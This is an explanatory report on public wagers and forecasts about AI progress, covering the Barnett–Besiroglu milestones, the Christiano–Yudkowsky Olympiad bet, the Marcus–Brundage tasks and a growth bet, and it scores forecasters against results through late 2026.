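Tyler Cowen, Caplan's colleague at George Mason, has made a similar challenge, asking why people who are so sure of disaster don't trade on it in financial markets. *Betting on AI risk* considers two common answers. Some pessimists say they got rich by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, but those shares were a bet on AI becoming important, not deadly. Others say no trade can pay off if everyone dies. That answer works only if disaster comes without warning. If other investors will become frightened first, a pessimist could bet on falling share prices, with much the same risks as betting against bonds.

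## What the wagers on AI progress have shown

Most public wagers on AI progress are about milestones that AI might reach within a few years, so both bettors can expect to be alive when the bet is settled. Few have produced a winner so far. In one of the earliest, both sceptics gave up long before the deadline.

### Seven milestones

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu bet that no more than one of their seven milestones would occur. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3 to 1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. Less than a year later, Barnett reviewed the list and decided that he had misjudged almost every item.

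| What had to happen | What Barnett thought later |
|---|---|
| AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | Guessing gets 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A company trains one model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing power was doubling every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would be enough |
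| AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the test |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold may be easier to get than he had believed |
| A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed | He still thought he was right about this one |
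| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | The technology was already quite good, and most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two people took the bet. A forum user called Tomás B. accepted the even odds, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger chose the later deadline and risked $1,500 to win $500. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he thought it was still profitable because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

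A few months later, Google reported a much better score on MATH, and Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He had relied on what other people wrote about how hard the problems were, but now he downloaded them, looked through them, and found that many were simple calculations. The previous best score of 6.9%, which had made the test look almost impossible for AI, came from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already out of date.

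Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. Barnett didn't think he had strictly lost yet, but he paid almost three years before the first deadline because he thought he very probably would lose, and that if he did win it would be on a technicality.

In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett gave two reasons for his mistake. His timelines had been too long, and he hadn't noticed that he would lose unless progress slowed down a lot. The second reason has little to do with AGI. Anyone could have seen the problem by extending the existing trends a few years.

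Barnett mainly concluded from the MATH result that the problems were easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at maths. One of the people betting against him replied that if an old model could have solved so many of them with better prompting and cleaner data, AI had been more capable all along than people realised, and that this was also a reason to expect AGI sooner. The opponent offered to bet again on something harder than MATH. Barnett declined, saying he had been too careless the first time.

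The numbers also support the objection that someone could accept the post that prompted the offer, with its 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI, and still refuse the bet. Take someone who gives exactly 30% to such AI and is certain that at least two of the milestones would come first. To reach the 75% needed for the 3-to-1 bet, they must also believe that if AI doesn't become dangerous, the chance of two milestones is at least

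(0.75 − 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 64%.

The post had not claimed this. Barnett's even-odds offer was a better answer, because the post also said that big changes would be obvious within three years. But several readers objected that anyone willing to accept even odds on such milestones for 2026 must have short timelines himself.

Barnett disagreed, and he still did after losing. When a reader told him he should now accept the claim about dangerous AI, he answered that many things, including regulation and war, could keep the world from changing much until long after very impressive software existed. Over two years, his median date for AI scoring very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI radically transforming the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The two medians were still more than twenty years apart.

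### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how smoothly AI would advance, and they looked for a question on which their predictions differed. They had trouble finding one that would resolve before what Christiano called "the end of days". They settled on whether an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 under the contest's time limits. The Olympiad sets six problems each year for the world's best school students. Christiano put the chance of gold below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests.

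They bet credibility instead of money and measured it in bits, where gaining one bit means that onlookers should double the weight they give to your opinion relative to your opponent's. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two people gave to what happened. Taking the forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
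- If none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

The prizes are so unequal because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, so neither would be much surprised by its absence. The terms are still fair, because each man expected to gain by his own estimate. Yudkowsky, who gave a gold medal a 16% chance, expected to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits, and Christiano, who gave it an 8% chance, expected to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.04 bits.

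A money bet can produce the same ratios. Suppose each man has $1,000, they trade at a price of 12%, midway between their estimates, and both set their stakes with the Kelly formula. Christiano then risks $333 and Yudkowsky $45. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with $1,333 and Christiano with $667, a ratio of two to one. If none does, Christiano has $1,045 and Yudkowsky $955, a ratio of about 1.1 to one.

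One reader thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be a large overreaction, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. He was also uneasy about the bet because he suspected that most people working in deep learning would agree with Yudkowsky and give a figure even higher than 16%, which would make his own forecast the unusual one.

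In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced that their experimental language models had solved five of the year's six problems, just enough for gold. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky appears to have published a verdict on whether this settled their question. One reader of the original post thought the announcements didn't quite meet the terms but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought they met a looser test, which required only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025. If the result counts, Yudkowsky gets his bit. He had still considered the event unlikely, so he was less wrong than Christiano but had not predicted it.

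Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals AI models won at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little about what AI could do. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems from 5 to 25 and that of the unsolved one at 50, a level he calls brutal. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest that spring, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad, though it solved only four of the six problems that year. The 2025 Olympiad had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show whether the new models were any better. Epoch AI did credit them with reliability, since each had only one attempt and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

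A mathematician who had served on the jury of a similar contest had warned, in a comment on the forecasts, that an AI could score well without being close to solving the hardest problem. In the 2015 Olympiad, he said, an AI might have scored 35 points out of 42 by solving only the five more mechanical problems. Ten years later, the two models got the same score by solving every problem but the last. Christiano had also expected that at least one of the four possible contests would be fairly easy, and he said in advance that a gold without the hardest problem would change his mind less.

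Epoch's argument is about what people learned in July 2025 if they already knew what AI could do in May. Christiano gave his 8% forecast when AI could do none of this. Most of the evidence against it came from models that solved such problems in the months before the contest, and the medal confirmed it. The gold is therefore reasonable evidence that he underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about whether progress is smooth or abrupt, which he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about.

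### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to cover much more than mathematics. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and characters, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
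2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the *New York Times*, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert.
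7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AI must do tasks 7 to 9 with little or no human involvement. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both men agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

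The bettors thought carefully about some problems that affect other AI questions. Ten unrelated systems wouldn't count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, using around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. AI also doesn't fail a task merely because nobody has tried it, which avoids the problem with Metaculus's use of an old Atari game. Because the terms are this flexible, a panel of judges has to decide what was feasible, which may take them months.

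Brundage should have taken the bet only if he was at least 91% sure of winning, since he breaks even at 20,000/22,000. If the ten tasks were equally hard and independent of each other, he would have to give each of them about an 89% chance, including writing the Pulitzer-calibre books. Marcus needed only a 9% chance of winning, so his acceptance is compatible with almost any view about AI. The two men warned readers in a note not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

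Brundage and Marcus have both promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities. This leaves the odds unchanged, because Brundage can still lose control of $20,000 or gain control of $2,000. But losing won't hurt him much if Marcus picks a charity Brundage also likes.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, his side of the bet had an expected loss of about $16,000.

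The first year went well for Marcus. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, thought at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but couldn't do four of the ten (*2025 in AI predictions*). Marcus reached a similar verdict in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, writing that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any".

AI has made the clearest progress since then on task 10. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and written each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's Claude model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent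 mathematicians confirmed it a day later with several proof-checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Those arguments were AI's own, whereas the bet requires AI to formalise other people's. Under the clarified terms, it must succeed on all 20 papers from different areas, though the papers must rest almost entirely on results already in formal libraries. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this on those exact terms, but it would be surprising if systems that can formalise a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis couldn't pass by the end of 2027.

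Task 9 is harder to judge, even after the Riemann proof. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* includes a letter in which Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude then left him far behind. It is debatable whether that counts as "little" human involvement. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would also have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery.

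They might not agree that it has shifted a paradigm either. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects mathematicians' reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

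Astra's ten results are more plausibly the machine's own work. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that, according to OpenAI, finding all ten solutions used about $2,000 of computing at its public prices. That is a tiny fraction of what the bet allows for a single task. However, people chose the problems and helped prepare the manuscripts, and OpenAI admitted that Astra had failed on other major problems.

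For the programming task, the word "reliably" matters a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some software jobs that would take a person years, provided the results are easy and cheap to check and the work needs little new thinking. For a 90% success rate, it predicts a limit of hours or days. By early 2026, AI agents had written a working web browser and a C compiler, each far longer than 10,000 lines, but both had bugs. A non-expert's vague description would make the job harder still.

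At the start of the year, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) called it fairly certain that AI without special training couldn't play *Pokémon* or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old, but gave an 80% chance that it could by December. The bet requires AI to play more than one game and to learn quickly.

The other tasks depend largely on taste, and the judges haven't ruled on any of them. Marcus needs three failures to win. AI could fail the two tasks that require books and screenplays good enough for the top prizes, and then a single bug in the code or an invented case in a legal brief might give him the third. Brundage could therefore lose even if AI continues to make astonishing discoveries. One of the first readers to comment on the bet thought that tasks 7 to 9 went well beyond what most people mean by AGI and that Marcus had got a good deal.

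### Changed minds and unanswered offers

Besiroglu has also bet on fast progress. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt gave him 3-to-1 odds that AI wouldn't be able to write outstanding mathematics papers on its own by 2030. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. The papers must be in number theory and as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, was publishing in 2025. The AI gets no detailed guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt himself decides whether it has succeeded.

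At those odds, Litt needed to be more than 75% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. Less than a year later, he wrote in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) that he expected to lose. He said he had misjudged even the models that already existed, and that this showed more in the tone of his comments than in their content. The Riemann proof is number theory, but it probably doesn't settle the bet, because Alpöge guided the work and nobody has yet turned the proof into a readable paper.

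Litt's candour matters because he is judging his own bet. Two other people have also staked $1,000 each on whether he will say at the end of 2030 that AI has produced any interesting mathematics. Their bet depends on his verdict, as the AGI question in the 2022 tournament depended on Bostrom's.

Some older wagers still have years to run. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have bet through the Long Bets service on whether a computer will pass a demanding Turing test by the end of 2029. Caplan has bet Barnett that AI won't be able to do well on his economics exams in 2029. In early 2025, traders on Manifold gave the computer a 64% chance of passing the Turing test and Caplan a 7% chance of beating Barnett. Barnett is betting on rapid progress this time, so both people who made the 2022 offer have since done so.

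A sceptic about the AI business also became less confident in his bet. He staked $5,000 against $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, as measured by AI companies' revenue. In the discussion under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he lowered his estimated chance of winning to 25% and then to about 12.5%, below the roughly 17% he needed to break even, because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. He still thought a crash was fairly likely at some point, but less likely by the bet's deadline.

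Other offers have not resulted in bets. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over what they considered a rosy and misleading picture of AI. Musk doesn't appear to have accepted. His silence is poor evidence about his beliefs, because $500,000 is too little to matter to him and he had nothing to gain from giving his critics more attention.

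### Why fast progress wins benchmark bets

Supporters of fast progress won the 2022 bet, have the better claim to the Olympiad question and will probably win Litt's bet. If each were a fair coin toss, they would have a one-in-eight chance of winning all three. The results are also less independent than coin tosses, because all three depend on AI's ability at mathematics, and the Olympiad was one of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones. Someone who foresaw only that AI would improve quickly at mathematics could have won all three without knowing anything about robots, office work or the date of AGI.

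Forecasts that people don't bet on look different. Taylor found that most of the predictions she collected about 2025 overestimated AI. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. Another offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own system would be AGI by the end of the year, meaning that it could prove theorems as well as he could. Taylor warned that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make bold predictions about the next year.

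Bets are subject to a similar selection effect, because the sceptics proposed the terms in 2022 and chose milestones that seemed difficult to them. They also allowed four to eight years, whereas most of the failed predictions on Taylor's list allowed one or two. The same rate of progress could produce both patterns if enthusiasts overestimate what will happen in one year and sceptics underestimate what will happen in five.

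The people who accept these bets are also unusual. Barnett was surprised that so few people wanted to bet against him in 2022, and a reader wondered whether the many forum members with short timelines really believed in them. Barnett's explanation was that hardly anyone, including him, had examined the benchmarks closely enough to see how easy they were. The late payout probably discouraged people too.

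A more basic problem is that bettors need a clear test, and AI improves fastest where one exists. Yudkowsky wrote after the Riemann proof that its methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". Bettors and developers both pick benchmarks and mathematics because the results are easy to check, so bets are likely to be about the things AI learns first. Barnett still thought he was right about only one item on his list, the dishwashing robot, whose work a computer can't easily check.

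Yudkowsky finds this alarming because companies can also test whether they have made a better AI. He said that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more clearly than any other mathematical result, and that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. If he is right, the milestones are stronger evidence about AGI than they appear, because skill at testable problems could speed up AI research and then everything else.

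Understanding AI considers this possible but also describes a world in which AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, takes a firmer position. It argues that high scores on known tests don't show general intelligence, which requires a system to cope flexibly with unfamiliar situations. It lists correct solutions to open mathematical problems among the achievements that people mistake for AGI.

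The bettors distinguish AI milestones from economic change. In the year he bet that AI would be excellent at mathematics by 2030, Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later. Barnett said in 2025 that he expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct "based on vibes" until about 2029, but didn't expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year before 2030. If both are right, people betting on fast progress could win many more bets on milestones while most people's working lives stay much the same.

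### Betting on growth itself

In August 2026, five people bet on economic growth rather than AI milestones. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen have staked $60,000 in total against $240,000, of which $200,000 is Ho's, so they break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

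At an ordinary growth rate of 2% a year, output per person takes about seven years to rise by 15%. For MacAskill's side to win, it would have to rise that much in one year. The terms don't require AI to be the cause, but it is hard to think of anything else that could make a rich country grow that fast.

The bettors spent two days on X closing loopholes. If output per person fell by 15% in a slump and recovered completely within a year, it would have grown by nearly 18% from the bottom, since 100/85 ≈ 1.18. The terms keep such a rebound from counting by comparing each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier. They also specify that only humans count as people. If the government ever included AI systems in the population, dividing output among them could hide a boom.

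The bet still has weaknesses. All payments rise with inflation, but if the fast side valued its winnings at half their face value after a boom, it would need a 33% chance of winning to break even, instead of 20%. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might have less chance to influence events by then. Nobody has put money aside, so everyone is relying on the others' reputations.

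A slow result wouldn't prove that AI timelines are long. AGI could arrive in 2032 and take more than two years to have such an effect, or legal limits and energy shortages could hold growth at 8%, which would still be extraordinary. But a fast result would be much stronger evidence of transformative AI than another gold medal, because developers can't train a model to raise GDP as they can train it to pass a mathematics test. The bet ends as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter. If none does, Moll and Ho will collect in early 2034.

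## How the forecasts have scored so far

By late November 2026, forecasters had mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks and, by a wide margin, how much revenue AI companies would earn. Many of the boldest public predictions had proved too fast, while forecasts that the wider economy would barely change had held up.

The table gives selected results. The oldest forecasts come from a contest that Steinhardt commissioned as a professor at Berkeley and graded in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results of the 2022 tournament, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives those of a 2025 survey by the website AI Digest. The institute has also compared some of its LEAP panel's forecasts with events, most directly in *What Experts and Superforecasters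 Think About the Future of AI Research*. The remaining rows come from Todd and Taylor.

| Who forecast, and when | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | Best score on MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Steinhardt |
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | Best score on MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | Steinhardt |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Yes | Forecasting Research Institute |
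| AI Digest respondents, start of 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest respondents, start of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest respondents, start of 2025 | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
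| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Todd |
| Benjamin Todd, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Todd |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematical problem | About 2054 | Probably 2026 | Todd |
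| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | "Probably" | Mostly false | Taylor |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months | Yes | False in the relevant sense | Taylor |

### Steinhardt's contest

In 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index ran a 100-question tournament on AI progress that drew 2,700 predictions. Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus reported an average Brier score of 0.146 in a talk summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). That is much better than the 0.25 someone would get by always answering 50%, but many questions hadn't resolved yet, and easy questions can also produce a good average.

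Steinhardt's contest was a harder test. In August 2021 he asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of each June through 2025. The prize pool was $5,000 per question. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. A result of 50.3% came out in June 2022, on the day the first year's forecasts resolved. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better that year.

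The MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may account for part of the miss. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety group about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that AI would score above 50.3% by 2026, and AI reached that score in 2022.

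Results on the other two benchmarks were closer to the forecasts. AI did somewhat better than forecast at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat worse at recognising images subtly altered to fool it. Forecasters had given both results a reasonable probability. So even in 2022, the forecast error depended on what the benchmark measured, and AI's robustness improved more slowly than its capabilities.

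In the second year, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed in order by the 2022 tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind.

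Sarma and colleagues use these results to argue for tracking which kinds of forecaster do best on AI. That is sensible, but the ranking is a weak basis for choosing between forecasters. It rests on two benchmarks, and the tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus's forecasts for the same year.

His check on his own reasoning may be more informative than the ranking, because a forecaster can get two numbers right by luck, and getting the causes right as well is better evidence that he understands the subject. In 2022 he listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and how much each might add. Most of them did contribute, but he had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

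### The 2022 tournament's near-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. For four AI questions, the table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
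| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts were less surprised every time. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent. If they were, multiplying the ratios in the last column would give evidence of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If they amount to a single result, the evidence is about 2.8 to 1, the geometric mean of the ratios. The right figure is somewhere between the two, probably nearer the lower one.

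Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters and experts had predicted $4.50 and $3.50 respectively. These misses are some evidence against the theory that superforecasters do badly on AI because they expect the world to stay the same. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their climate forecasts less accurate. Their lead on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of AI.

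Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

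*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports a 2016 survey of AI experts, notes that political experts do worse than crude extrapolation, but expresses hope that AI experts could use the steady trends in their own field. So far, people seem to forecast best when they rely mostly on the trend.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest survey is the clearest exception to the pattern of forecasts underestimating AI progress. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with answers that a computer can check. On RE-Bench, a test of open-ended machine-learning research, their median forecast of 1.1 was very close to the actual result of 1.13. They expected a higher score than AI achieved on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix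 real software problems.

Respondents did worst on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they forecast a score of 62% and AI scored 82%. Some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because the results would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected what they thought companies would publish as well as what they thought AI could do.

The respondents' revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The companies' revenue was probably about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought it to only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

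LEAP's panelists forecast slower progress on benchmarks than the AI Digest group did. Todd says his forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was higher than most panelists', but AI had reached about 40% a year before that deadline. He had expected a score of 97% in 2030, and AI was already at 94% by September 2026.

The published results for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, conflict. The median LEAP expert forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the institute says the answer for 2026 can't now be lower than that. Todd, however, gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025.

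The two figures probably refer to different problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported 53% for the best model on medium problems and 0% on hard ones. Todd's number may be a later score, or it may come from the medium problems, in which case it shouldn't be compared with a forecast about hard ones. The safer figure is 33%, still well above the experts' 14% and Todd's own forecast of 23%.

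That 33% came from solving five of fifteen problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that several earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of fifteen about one time in twenty, and when many models take a test, the best score is more likely to be partly luck. The experts were too pessimistic, but we can't tell by how much from this result alone.

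The Forecasting Research Institute also asked people to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours, but not the experts' median of 3.4 hours or the superforecasters' 3.5. Those two forecasts can't be called wrong until the year ends, but most of the improvement they predicted happened in under three weeks. Todd forecast 6 hours and thinks he is on track.

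Ordinary use of AI has also grown faster than expected. According to Todd, most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. This error was much smaller than the one on FrontierMath.

### A major open problem in mathematics

The largest apparent error came from AI Impacts' survey of December 2024. Its median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians hadn't formally validated it when Todd wrote in late October, and he thought validation could take several years. The November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium problem, is better established, though a mathematician guided the AI at the start.

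If the Riemann proof counts, AI solved the problem in two years, while the survey's median forecast was thirty. That alone doesn't make the median a bad forecast, because half of all well-calibrated medians turn out to be too late. The forecast should be judged by the probability that respondents gave to such an early date. If a typical respondent thought the problem equally likely to be solved in each year that it remained open, a 50% chance by 2054 implies a chance of about 5% by the end of 2026.

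Forecasters who had seen much more evidence hardly did better. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI superforecasters gave a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. A few people expected rapid progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, predicted in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would appear within a year or so. Gary Marcus called one of Schmidt's forecasts "pure fantasy".

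### How the authors of *AI 2027* grade it

The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. Todd reports that the group's Q2.5 2026 update found that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between about July 2027 and February 2028.

This is a good result for such a detailed story, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Actual revenue was higher than in the scenario, where the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

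But the authors are grading themselves, and to produce a single percentage they have to decide how to weigh a revenue figure against a test score or a political event. The 2025 and 2026 chapters are also the least unusual part of the story. The story's most disputed claim is that AI will speed up AI research so much in 2027 that everything else follows quickly. Forecasters could match the first eighteen months almost perfectly by extending existing trends and still be wrong about that speedup.

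A scenario can also prove more accurate than its authors' probabilities. In 2025, Lifland's model, with his preferred settings, put the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2031. By late 2026, his group expected the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone slowed development. If the group is right, the original scenario was a better guide than the more cautious forecast that followed it.

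### Predictions that were too fast

Taylor collected failed predictions about 2025. One of the best known was Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Someone else expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year, but the best score was 37.2%. Another thought that within six months an AI agent called Manus would be good enough to replace half of all white-collar jobs.

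AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, of which only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The four misses include Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which makes a low success rate likely, since cautious predictions rarely become famous.

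Some of the verdicts depend on interpretation. Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense" because she doesn't think the number of lines matters. Amodei didn't say which code he meant or how to count it, so a defender could pick a measure that makes the forecast look more accurate.

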